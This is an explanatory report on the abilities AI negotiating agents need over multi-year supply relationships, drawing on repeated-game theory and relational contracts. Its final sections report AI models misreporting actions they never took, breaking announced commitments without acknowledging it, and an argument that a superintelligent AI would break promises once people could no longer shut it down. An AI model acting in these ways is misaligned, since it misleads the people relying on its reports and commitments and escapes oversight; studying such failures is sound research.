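# What AI agents need in order to negotiate and cooperate over years

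## What a negotiation that lasts for years demands

In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests settle the terms on which they will deal with each other. Some negotiations concern a single exchange, such as the sale of a used machine, after which the parties need never meet again. Others open or continue a relationship, such as a supply agreement, a joint research project or a treaty. The parties to such a relationship bargain repeatedly, and between rounds they must carry out what they agreed.

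Companies have begun to hand some of this work to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email, payment systems and program code over many steps to pursue a goal. An agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, and negotiates with a counterpart, which may be human or AI. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to reach binding supplier deals in volumes that no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) notes that Walmart's deals are "tail-spend" contracts, meaning the many small purchases that a large company rarely has the staff to negotiate. Larger and longer contracts still seem to involve people. Bao's *a16z对话* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with the head of the procurement-software company Lio, describes agents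 that settle small purchases alone, while engineers stay involved in long-term supplier contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This is one vendor's account of its own product. Whether agents could also run the long contracts depends on abilities that a short negotiation hardly tests.

### A five-year supply relationship

Suppose a water pump maker buys its cast-iron housings from a foundry. The two companies sign a five-year agreement for about 2,000 housings a month, and each assigns an AI agent to manage it. Each agent can write emails, place or confirm orders, approve payments up to a limit and look up its own company's stock and production figures. Every January the agents renegotiate the price.

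The first year goes smoothly. In the second, three deliveries arrive late. The foundry's agent blames a broken furnace and asks the pump maker's agent to waive the penalty. In return it promises that the foundry will supply the pump maker first if castings ever run short, and the pump maker's agent accepts. In the third year the price of scrap iron doubles within weeks, the foundry can fill only 60% of its orders, and a rival of the pump maker offers a premium for immediate delivery. In the fourth year the purchasing manager who wrote the instructions for the pump maker's agent leaves, and the successor cares less about price and more about having a second supplier. Throughout, both companies keep replacing the language models their agents run on.

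The example is invented, but its elements are common. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, studied Kenyan rose exporters and their foreign buyers, who negotiate volumes and prices at the start of each season. Of the 74 producers in their survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on volumes, quality or delivery schedule. Violence after the disputed election of December 2007 kept, on average, half the workers at firms in the affected regions from coming to work. Exporters there could not supply all their buyers and had to choose which to serve.

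The turnover of models is just as realistic. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's list of retirement dates for its AI models, shows that Claude Opus 4.1 lasted from August 2025 to August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 to November 2026. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a model fail after its retirement date. At that pace, each agent in the example would run on about five models in turn.

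### How it differs from a one-off sale

A one-off sale succeeds if it closes on good terms, which negotiation research judges against each party's walk-away value, or what that party gets if there is no deal. That value comes from the party's BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton introduced the term in *Getting to Yes*, according to the Program on Negotiation's *What is BATNA?* A deal is acceptable only if each side prefers it to its BATNA, and Sebenius, in *BATNAs in negotiation*, describes the range of such deals as the zone of possible agreement. If a seller could get $8,000 for a used machine from a scrap dealer, and the buyer could get a similar machine elsewhere for $11,000, any price in between is acceptable to both, and a more skilled seller gets closer to $11,000.

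Much of what is known about AI negotiators concerns this kind of success. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, each over a single supply contract that fixed a quantity and a payment. The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of them and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, leaving aside the cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest never did. These are good results, at least for the stronger models, but nobody in the experiment had to deliver anything afterwards. For the pump maker, a low price in January is worth little if the housings do not arrive in March. CBS News' *Getting Past Yes*, a digest of a Harvard Business Review article, similarly complains that human deal-makers focus on closing and too rarely ask how the agreement will work in practice. The walk-away value against which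 a deal is judged also changes over time. At the outset the pump maker could go to several other foundries. By the third year, with moulds cut to its drawings and castings scarce everywhere, its walk-away value is much lower.

Memory matters little in the sale of the machine because the whole negotiation fits into one conversation. In the supply relationship, who should get castings in the third year depends on a one-sentence promise in an email from the second. Nobody could have known then that this sentence, out of thousands, would matter. The pump maker's agent also needs to remember that the foundry made the promise in return for a waived penalty, which makes it harder for the foundry to dismiss it as a courtesy.

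A long relationship also leaves more time for a lie to be discovered while the two sides are still doing business. A seller who hides a crack in the machine has probably gone by the time the buyer finds it. The pump maker can find out that the foundry's story about the furnace was false with three years of business still ahead, perhaps because another customer mentions that its own castings arrived on time that week. The risk of being caught gives the foundry's agent a reason to be honest, provided that the pump maker's agent can connect the late evidence with the early statement. Some lies still go undiscovered. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that a buyer of roses could refuse payment and claim that the flowers arrived in bad condition, while the seller could always claim the opposite.

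The companies can avoid these difficulties for the machine by writing everything down at the start, because the deal covers one object, one price and one date. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2019) describes long-term contracts of any complexity as "inevitably incomplete" because the parties cannot anticipate everything that may happen. Fixing a term can even create a temptation to break the contract. *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market* (Blouin and Macchiavello) compared the market price of coffee at delivery with the price that futures markets had predicted when the parties signed. Where the price had risen unexpectedly, sellers broke more fixed-price contracts, since they could get more elsewhere, but they did not break more contracts whose price followed the market. The estimates suggest that roughly half of all the defaults were strategic,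 meaning that the sellers could have delivered but chose not to. Tying the price of housings to the price of scrap iron would therefore remove one temptation from the example, but it would not settle who gets the castings when there are too few.

The yearly price talks are a compromise between fixing the price in advance and leaving it open. In *Short-Term, Long-Term, and Continuing Contracts*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2015) study such arrangements, which usually roll over from one period to the next. Parties who commit to trade for the full term have to renegotiate if the trade stops being worthwhile, while those with a short contract have to negotiate a new one whenever the trade is still worthwhile.

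Parties to a long negotiation may also have to keep dealing with each other after a breach. The buyer of a faulty machine can demand a refund, sue or write off the loss, but the pump maker still needs housings from the same foundry next month. The dispute can keep costing money even if neither side openly breaches again. Frydlinger and Hart model this through "shading", which means doing the work slightly worse in ways that no contract can prevent. A party that feels entitled to a payoff *s* but receives only *s′* shades until the other side has lost θ(*s* − *s′*), where θ is between 0 and 1.

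Suppose that during the shortage the pump maker could help by accepting rough castings and finishing them in its own workshop, which would cost it $150,000 and save the foundry $200,000. The foundry thinks a fair partner would do this, but the pump maker disagrees and refuses. If θ is 0.4, the foundry's resentment costs the pump maker 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000 in slow answers and careless work, so refusing is still cheaper than helping. Yet together the two companies lose $130,000, made up of the $50,000 net gain they would have had from the concession and the $80,000 from shading. Frydlinger and Hart doubt that the foundry would buy the concession for, say, $175,000, as textbook theory predicts, because it would be paying for something it believes it is owed.

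Their remedy is to write guiding principles such as loyalty and equity into the contract, so that the parties' ideas of a fair response to a shock are more alike. The argument assumes that most people are inclined to follow widely accepted moral norms. It is an open question how far that assumption holds for a language model, and whether an AI agent would shade at all.

### What a language-model agent consists of

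Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Software sends the model a text containing its instructions and the state of affairs so far. The model answers with a message or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up how many housings are in stock. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back, repeating the process until the job is done.

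At any moment, a model can only take into account what fits in its limited context window. It also helps to leave room, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. Five years of emails, orders and delivery notes would be too much. One common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and continues from the summary. Another is external memory, in which the agent writes notes to a file outside the context window and reads them back later. Both require somebody to decide what to keep, and Anthropic warns that heavy compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. The promise about scarce castings is such a detail, and a summary from the second year might well omit it and read "late deliveries resolved, penalty waived".

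Keeping a complete record also helps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system with three parts: the loop that calls the model (the harness), a lasting log of everything that happened (the session), and a separate environment where the model runs code and edits files (the sandbox). The log is stored outside the context window, and the agent can reread any part of it. If the harness crashes, a new one resumes from the last entry. The record can therefore remain available after every model that contributed to it has been replaced, though the agent still has to know that the log contains something worth looking for.

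A new model with the same records may behave differently. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it came near the limit of its context window, so it built a workaround into the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, which made the workaround useless. Models also differ in how they bargain. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model negotiate with each other under common instructions, buyers got 70% of the gains on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. If the foundry changed provider between two Januaries, the pump maker's agent could face a different negotiator under the old name. Human organisations have a similar problem when staff change, and some plan for it. CBS News cites IBM Global Services, whose negotiators meet jointly with the counterpart to brief the people who will carry out the contract on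 its terms and purpose.

### Running time, task length and calendar time

Three measures of time are easy to confuse. Running time is how long an agent works by the clock. Task length is how long the same work would take a person. The calendar time of a relationship is the span over which its events affect one another. The January price talks might take an agent twenty minutes and a human buyer two days, as part of a five-year relationship.

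The best-known measurements concern task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) stresses that this is not how long an AI can work independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

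The supply relationship has some of both. Most days consist of short, separate jobs, such as checking an invoice or confirming a shipment, which an agent with a modest time horizon could do. But a few matters continue throughout the relationship, and a promise made in the second year can change the right way to do a job that looks routine in the third. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. A long time horizon is therefore encouraging, but the pump maker cannot tell from it whether its agent will handle those continuing matters well.

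### The abilities in question

The example calls for eight abilities, which the table sets beside the moments that require them.

| Ability | Where the example requires it |
|---|---|
| Remembering | In year three the pump maker's agent has to find the promise from year two, and what the foundry received for it. |
| Judging the counterpart | The pump maker's agent has to decide whether to believe the story about the furnace. |
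| Earning trust | At the start neither agent has a record with the other, and each has to build one. |
| Making credible commitments | The foundry's agent has to give the pump maker a reason to believe in priority during a shortage. |
| Keeping commitments | The foundry's agent has to turn down the rival's premium. |
| Repairing a breach | After the late deliveries, the agents have to settle the damage and go on trading. |
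| Carrying out long work reliably | The agents have to handle orders and payments for some 120,000 housings without losing track. |
| Staying true to the principal's aims as these change | The pump maker's agent has to serve a new manager with new priorities. |

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a survey of research on cooperation among AI systems and people, groups the relevant capabilities under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Judging the counterpart belongs under understanding, and some of the backing for a promise has to come from institutions such as courts. The longer list is more useful here because it separates things that can fail independently. The foundry's agent might fully intend to keep its promise but be unable to prove it, which is a failure of credibility. It might also back the promise with a deposit and then forget it after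 a change of model, which would look to the pump maker much like breaking it for money.

Researchers can partly measure the link between trust and temptation. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships*, a summary of the Kenyan study, explains that a relationship must be worth at least as much as the largest temptation the parties resist to preserve it. For rose growers the temptation peaks around Valentine's Day, when auction prices are highest. A grower who still delivers to a regular buyer at the usual price shows that the relationship is worth at least the extra money the auction would have brought. Such relationships typically start small and grow as the exporter proves reliable. The pump maker and the foundry might likewise start with a few hundred housings a month. The theory of repeated games gives more exact conditions under which future business outweighs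 a present gain.

The last ability in the table can conflict with the ability to keep commitments. Liang and Xu call an agent's prompt, the written instructions it receives, its mandate. In their experiment, the degree of patience stated in the mandate accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the parties split the gains. In the example, a manager who has since left wrote the agent's mandate. The successor wants to move half the orders to a second supplier, but the company may still owe the foundry a minimum volume until the fifth year. Obeying the new instruction could put the company in breach, but holding to the old mandate would mean ignoring the person now entitled to instruct the agent. The agent has to recognise the conflict and raise it with the new manager, who may not know about the commitment.

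## What the theory of repeated dealings requires

The pump maker can rely on the foundry's promise to supply it first only if the foundry would lose more by breaking the promise than it would gain from a rival's premium. Game theorists study such choices using the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting means taking a gain now at the other's expense. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024) reports that these are the most common values in the literature. For the foundry and the pump maker, each month could be one round of the game. The foundry cooperates by sending sound castings on time, and the pump maker cooperates by paying promptly and not inventing complaints.

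In a single round, a player who cares only about its own points should defect, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players reason this way and end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. They can do better in a repeated game, where they face the same choice many times and can react to each other's past moves.

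### When future business outweighs a present gain

Suppose that both players cooperate until one of them defects, and that from then on both defect in every round. Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts today. A point in the next round is worth δ points now, a point in the round after that δ², and so on. Cooperating forever is therefore worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

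3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The discount factor, δ, gives future payoffs less weight because money next month is worth slightly less than money today and because the relationship may end before then. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod notes that a player may move away, change jobs, die or go bankrupt. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) treats δ as simply the chance of another round, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − δ). A discount factor of 1/2 then means two rounds on average. By this standard, even a short expected relationship is enough to keep a partner honest, provided the other player notices and remembers every defection.

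### What forgetting costs

Let q be the probability that the cheated player notices a defection and still remembers it in the next round. If so, cooperation ends for good. If not, both players carry on as if nothing had happened. A single defection, followed by a return to cooperation, is then worth

5 + δ[q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3]/(1 − δ).

Defecting is no better than steady cooperation if δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). Checking a single defection is enough, because a player who gets away with one faces the same choice again.

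| Chance that a defection is noticed and remembered (q) | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation | Expected rounds at that discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 11 |

An agent that forgets half of its counterpart's breaches can still deter cheating in a fairly short relationship. One that forgets nine breaches in ten needs a counterpart who expects about eleven rounds of business. The counterpart makes this calculation, so its estimate of q is what matters. If the pump maker's agent mentions last March's short delivery in passing, the foundry's agent learns that its counterpart keeps track of breaches.

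Late discovery of cheating has a similar effect. If discovery takes *d* rounds, the cheater collects 5 points *d* times before the punishment starts, and cooperation requires δ^*d* ≥ 1/2. With monthly rounds, the threshold for δ rises from 0.50 to 0.89 if a lie about a furnace goes undetected for six months, and to 0.94 if it goes undetected for a year.

The length of an agent's memory seems to matter less than its reliability. In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) studied players who react only to the other side's last *n* moves. For every *n*, including *n* = 1, they found strategies that sustain full cooperation, and a counterpart gains nothing from having a longer memory. If the foundry's agent reacts only to last month, older events that the pump maker's agent remembers won't affect how the foundry's agent responds. In an experiment with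 people, *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (2021), cooperation rose sharply once players could see any history, and it was highest when they could see two rounds.

These results depend on every move being plainly either cooperation or defection when the player makes it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the supply relationship, whether a move is a defection can depend on earlier promises. Selling scarce castings to the highest bidder in the third year is ordinary business unless the foundry promised otherwise in the second. An agent that remembers only recent months would not recognise the sale as a defection, because it would have forgotten the promise.

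### Known endings and replaced agents

The five-year agreement has an end date, and in the prisoner's dilemma a known end date removes the reason to cooperate in any round. If each month is one round, neither side has future business to lose in month 60, so both defect. Both can foresee this in month 59 and know that cooperating won't change what happens in month 60, so they defect then too. The same argument applies to month 58 and every earlier month.

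Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, observe that players nonetheless seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. They build on an explanation by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which each player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. Suppose the pump maker's agent sees a 99% chance that the foundry will defect every month and a 1% chance that it will cooperate every month until somebody cheats it. Ignoring discounting, defecting from the start earns 60 points against the first kind of foundry and 64 against the second, or 60.04 on average. Cooperating until the last month, but switching to defection if the foundry defects first, earns 59 points against the first kind and 182 against the second, or 60.23 on average, so even a 1% chance of the second kind makes it worth opening with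 cooperation.

The argument's weakness is that it works for many kinds of doubt. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that by choosing a suitable kind of "irrational" opponent, however unlikely, one can justify any outcome that would be stable in a game without an end. It is more practical to leave the end open, as the rolling contracts that Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart studied usually do.

Replacing an agent can also make future rounds count for less. In the example, each agent changes model about once a year, a chance of roughly 1 in 12 in any month. If any change erased the history and ended the understanding between the two sides, a monthly discount factor of 0.99 would fall to 0.99 × (11/12)², or about 0.83. That is enough to sustain cooperation if the agents remember at least half of all breaches, but not if they remember one in ten. For the yearly price talks, where one round lasts twelve months,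 the discount factor would drop to about 0.11, too low to sustain cooperation even with perfect memory. A retirement date announced in advance would be worse, because the counterpart could treat it as the last round.

None of this needs to happen, because the companies receive the profits and outlive their models. The discount factor stays near 0.99 if the next model inherits the records and honours the promises in them, and if the counterpart believes that it will.

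### Mistakes and forgiveness

Ending cooperation forever is a severe response to one bad month. A milder strategy, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In the 1980s, Axelrod held two computer tournaments in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, and tit for tat won both on total points. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), a critique of the conclusions people have drawn from the tournaments, stresses that tit for tat can never score more than its partner in a single match.

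Under tit for tat, a single mistake can set off a long run of retaliation. Suppose both agents use the strategy, and one month the pump maker's payment goes to a closed account. The foundry's agent sees a defection and retaliates the next month, while the pump maker's agent, which has seen only cooperation, cooperates. They then swap roles each month until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a very long game with rare errors, the pair spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in this alternation. Each agent therefore averages (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 2.25 points a round, instead of the 3 it would get from constant mutual cooperation.

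Making mistakes rarer doesn't change the average, because it also makes chances to escape rarer. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) likewise found that performance falls drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Rarer errors do take longer to appear. If each agent errs in 1% of its moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. That is most of the five years if a round is a month, but only ten weeks if the agents deal with each other every working day.

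Molander's remedy is to cooperate some of the time regardless of what the other side did. If each agent forgives a defection with probability 1/3, a mistake disturbs three rounds on average, and with 1% errors both players earn about 2.97 points a round. More forgiveness would end retaliation sooner but make the agents easier to exploit. A counterpart that always defects against a player who forgives with probability *p* gets 1 + 4*p* a round on average, which exceeds 3 once *p* is above 1/2. A counterpart that defects every other round and cooperates in between earns 5 and then 3*p* on average, which beats two rounds of mutual cooperation once *p* is above 1/3. For these payoffs, an agent can safely forgive at most one defection in three if its counterpart is perfectly patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit falls to about one in four.

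A tit-for-tat agent that forgets one breach in ten, and cooperates when it forgets, behaves like a mildly forgiving agent and benefits from it. Memory failures become harmful when the agent forgets more than a third of breaches, or when it blames a partner for a breach that partner didn't commit. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* (2024) models players who recall a cooperative act as a defection or the reverse. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) models players who confuse what happened in one game with what happened in another, possibly with a different partner. If an agent that manages forty suppliers blames the foundry for another supplier's late delivery, it can set off a cycle of retaliation.

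Players can also recover from mistakes without deliberate generosity. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) simulated populations of strategies under mutation and selection and found that a rule called Pavlov did unexpectedly well. A Pavlov player repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one of two Pavlov players defects by mistake, the other switches to defection in the next round while the first keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes after two bad rounds.

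However, the best way to forgive depends on the payoffs, and with those used here Pavlov is too lenient. A player who defects once against it gets 5 and then 1, while cooperating both times would earn 3 and 3. Both add up to 6, but the defector gets most of it sooner, so a player who is at all impatient does better by defecting.

### Many stable arrangements

Threats can sustain many patterns of behaviour besides permanent cooperation. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved that if players are patient enough, they can sustain any outcome that gives everyone more than they would get from an equilibrium of the single game. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Friedman's threat is the one used above, a permanent return to the single-game equilibrium.

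Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result, known as the folk theorem. With two patient players, any feasible outcome can be stable if it gives each player more than the other could force it down to. In their proof, if one player deviates, each keeps the other's payoff as low as it can for a limited time, and then both return to the agreed pattern. They also require the threats to be believable, which means a player must prefer carrying out a punishment to skipping it, perhaps because it would be punished for skipping it.

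The table applies the threat of permanent defection to some patterns in the pump maker's relationship with the foundry.

| Pattern | Pump maker's average | Foundry's average | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| The two take turns defecting | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| The foundry defects every other month and the pump maker never does | 1.5 | 4 | 0.84 |
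| Both always defect | 1 | 1 | any |

In the third pattern, the foundry cheats half the time by arrangement, and the pump maker accepts this because the alternative is 1 point a month forever. All four patterns are stable with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, so the patience that makes cooperation possible also makes a lopsided relationship hard to leave. The folk theorem does not predict which pattern the parties will reach, or whether they will reach any of them.

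So the parties still have to agree on a pattern and understand it in the same way. If the foundry's agent believes they are taking turns while the pump maker's agent expects steady cooperation, the foundry's first planned turn will look like a betrayal to the pump maker's agent. A developer can't avoid this problem by building in the best strategy, because Axelrod proved that when the future counts for enough, no strategy is best regardless of what the other player does.

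### When nobody can prove who is to blame

The pump maker's agent can see that a delivery is late but not whether the furnace broke, and even an honest foundry sometimes delivers late. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed a similar problem among the members of a cartel. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean weak demand or secret overproduction. In their model, whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, the firms compete for a limited period and then resume colluding.

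Suppose an honest foundry delivers late in 10% of months, while one that quietly sells castings elsewhere is late in 60%. The discount factor is 0.9. If every late delivery ends cooperation forever, the foundry stays honest, but an accident soon ends the relationship, and each side's discounted average payoff is only about 2.05. A four-month suspension after each late delivery is just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it raises the average to 2.53. Both figures are well below the 3 that uninterrupted cooperation would give. Nobody cheats in either case, so the loss comes from punishing accidents, and a better ability to judge excuses would reduce it. If honest foundries are late at least half as often as dishonest ones, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation through these suspensions.

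By the time a suspension begins, both agents can work out that the foundry was probably honest, and both would gain by skipping the punishment. Agents that can exchange a hundred messages in an afternoon could easily agree to do so. But if the foundry expects the pump maker to relent every time, the threat of suspension won't deter it from cheating. Permanent defection has the same problem, since two players earning 1 point each can always agree to cooperate again for 3 each.

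One solution is a punishment that the injured party would not want to cancel. After defecting, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, so the victim gets 5 and the offender 0, and then both cooperate again. A player deciding whether to cheat compares 5 followed by 0 with 3 followed by 3, and stays honest if δ is at least 2/3. This requires more patience than the threat of permanent defection, but it survives renegotiation because the victim profits from it. A penalty for late delivery works in much the same way. In the second year of the example, the pump maker's agent waived that penalty in return for a promise of priority. Honoring that promise would still penalize the foundry for its lateness, only later, but the foundry escapes any penalty if the pump maker's agent forgets the promise.

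### Promises that a contract cannot state

So far both players have known which acts count as defection. Companies often cannot write this down in advance, so they rely on relational contracts. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines these as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. A court can enforce only terms that the parties specified beforehand and that an outsider can verify afterwards. A relational contract can also depend on things that only the parties know. For example, the two companies may both know that the foundry did its best in a bad month, yet be unable to prove it to a judge. The paper also mentions a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements filled.

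Their model has a supplier, a buyer and a good that is worth more to this buyer than elsewhere. If either side breaks the informal agreement, the other never enters a new one with it. They may still trade, but they haggle over every transaction and split the difference between the good's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. The informal agreement sustains itself if

total temptation to break it ≤ (surplus per period from keeping it − surplus per period from the best fallback)/*r*,

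where *r* is the interest rate per period.

Suppose a housing is worth $100 to the pump maker and normally sells for $60 elsewhere, but for $90 during a shortage. Haggling would give a price of $80 in normal months and $95 in a shortage, but the two companies have an understanding that the price will always be $85. By breaking the understanding, the pump maker could save $5 a housing in a normal month, and the foundry could gain $10 a housing in a shortage. The total temptation is $15 a housing, or $30,000 on a month's 2,000 housings. Adding the two amounts makes sense, even though the companies face them in different months, because a fixed monthly payment can shift some of the relationship's benefits to whichever company has more reason to cheat.

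At an interest rate of 1% a month, the relationship needs to produce only $300 a month more than the fallback to hold together. The rate also has to cover the risk that the relationship ends for other reasons, which Baker and colleagues allow for by letting both parties "die together at a random date". If careless handovers meant that every change of model on either side ended the understanding, the effective rate would be about 20% a month, and the relationship would have to produce roughly $6,060 a month more than the fallback, about twenty times as much.

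A better fallback also weakens an agreement, because it makes the punishment for breaking it milder. Baker and colleagues show that even a mediocre spot market can make a better informal arrangement impossible, because the parties can turn to it after a breach. If AI agents make it quick and cheap to find new suppliers, they will improve one-off purchases but may undermine some long relationships. Ownership also changes how each side is tempted to cheat. If the pump maker owned the castings from the start, the foundry could not sell them to a rival, but the pump maker could take them without paying a promised bonus.

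### What the theory leaves out

Several of the abilities the supply relationship requires appear in these models as numbers. Memory is part of q. The difference between how often honest and dishonest partners look guilty measures how well an agent can judge its counterpart. The length and form of the punishment represent how a breach is repaired. A promise is credible only if the agent does better by keeping it, unless it is backed by a deposit or a program that the counterpart can read. In each case, the theory shows that cooperation fails below some threshold, at least for players who care only about their own payoff.

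Other abilities are so basic to the models that they are rarely stated. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, a study of how people remember partners, notes that reciprocity requires a player to identify each partner and recall their shared history. The standard game assumes that players can do both. For an AI agent, even identifying a partner takes work, since messages from the foundry may come from a new model, a new employee or an impostor. The standard game also assumes that the players know from the start which pattern they are following. Two companies that have never dealt with each other have to find out through small orders and minor disputes whether they understand the arrangement in the same way.

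The theory also mostly leaves out the ability to carry out long work reliably. Its models allow for an occasional random slip, but one misconfigured payment rule could produce the same "defection" every month, and forgiving it would not correct the error.

Most of the models also assume that a player's payoffs stay the same throughout. When the new purchasing manager takes over with different priorities, the game changes, and the foundry may not know it. The equations above don't cover how to tell a counterpart that the payoffs have changed, or which old promises should still hold.

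## When an AI agent's promise can be relied on

In the second year of the example, the foundry's agent promised that the pump maker would get castings first if they ever ran short. The pump maker can rely on this promise if the foundry's agent will be willing and able to keep it when a shortage comes. The pump maker's agent also has to be able to tell whether it will be, or it may turn down a good promise or pay for a worthless one.

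### Promises the software cannot keep

Ability is the easiest of these to check, because it depends on the agent's tools. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes cannot send a reminder tomorrow, even if it offers to. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sent models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. Four small models that had no tools and no information about when they would run again failed in 45.9% of responses, either by promising something impossible or by reporting an action they had not taken. The automated checker flagged too many replies, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after a generous correction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses, although it judged its own replies.

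Telling the small models what they could do between messages cut their failure rate to 25.0%. The same information did not help models that had a scheduling tool but sometimes promised a reminder without using it. A stricter instruction never to promise anything they hadn't scheduled removed most failures among models without tools, but it made models with a scheduling tool refuse more often to set reminders they could have set.

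The foundry's promise is harder to keep than a promised reminder because it has to last for years and other people have to carry it out, such as the planner who assigns castings to orders. Tang and colleagues count a promise on a third party's behalf as empty if the agent has no way to pass the task on. The pump maker's agent could therefore ask to see the priority rule in the foundry's order system, which would be better evidence than a second assurance.

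### The argument that AI promises last only while they pay

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that AI systems will want to keep their promises. They argue that people keep promises, even to those who can no longer do anything for them, because of how humans evolved. Keeping promises is useful among people who will deal with each other again, but the benefit lies far in the future, so natural selection could not easily produce people who keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. An instinctive distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve, and it keeps people honest even when they would gain by cheating.

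Developers train AI models by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to improve its output. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process will produce a sense of honour like the one humans have. An AI could instead keep promises only when doing so served its goals.

Their main case is an AI that people can still shut down, which offers humanity a share of the future in return for being allowed to grow into a superintelligence. After that, nobody could punish the AI for breaking its promise, so it would have no practical reason to keep it. They compare this to European colonists who broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist.

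Even an AI that could bind itself would have trouble making the deal, because people could not distinguish its commitment from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these people to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it does not. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should accept only if the car has at least an 80% chance of working. A dishonest seller who knows that the buyer cannot tell whether a car works will offer the broken ones.

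Much of this does not apply to the foundry. Its agent will not become powerful enough to ignore courts and customers, and the foundry will still want to sell castings next year. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They expect this to fail in a superintelligence, and no experiment on current models can settle whether they are right. It is easier to test how well such training works in current models.

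### What training and repetition achieve

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put nine models into one-off games, told each what it had publicly announced, and asked for its actual move. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had chosen the announcements, and the prompt told the models to maximise their own payout. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking their word without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those where their gain would harm it.

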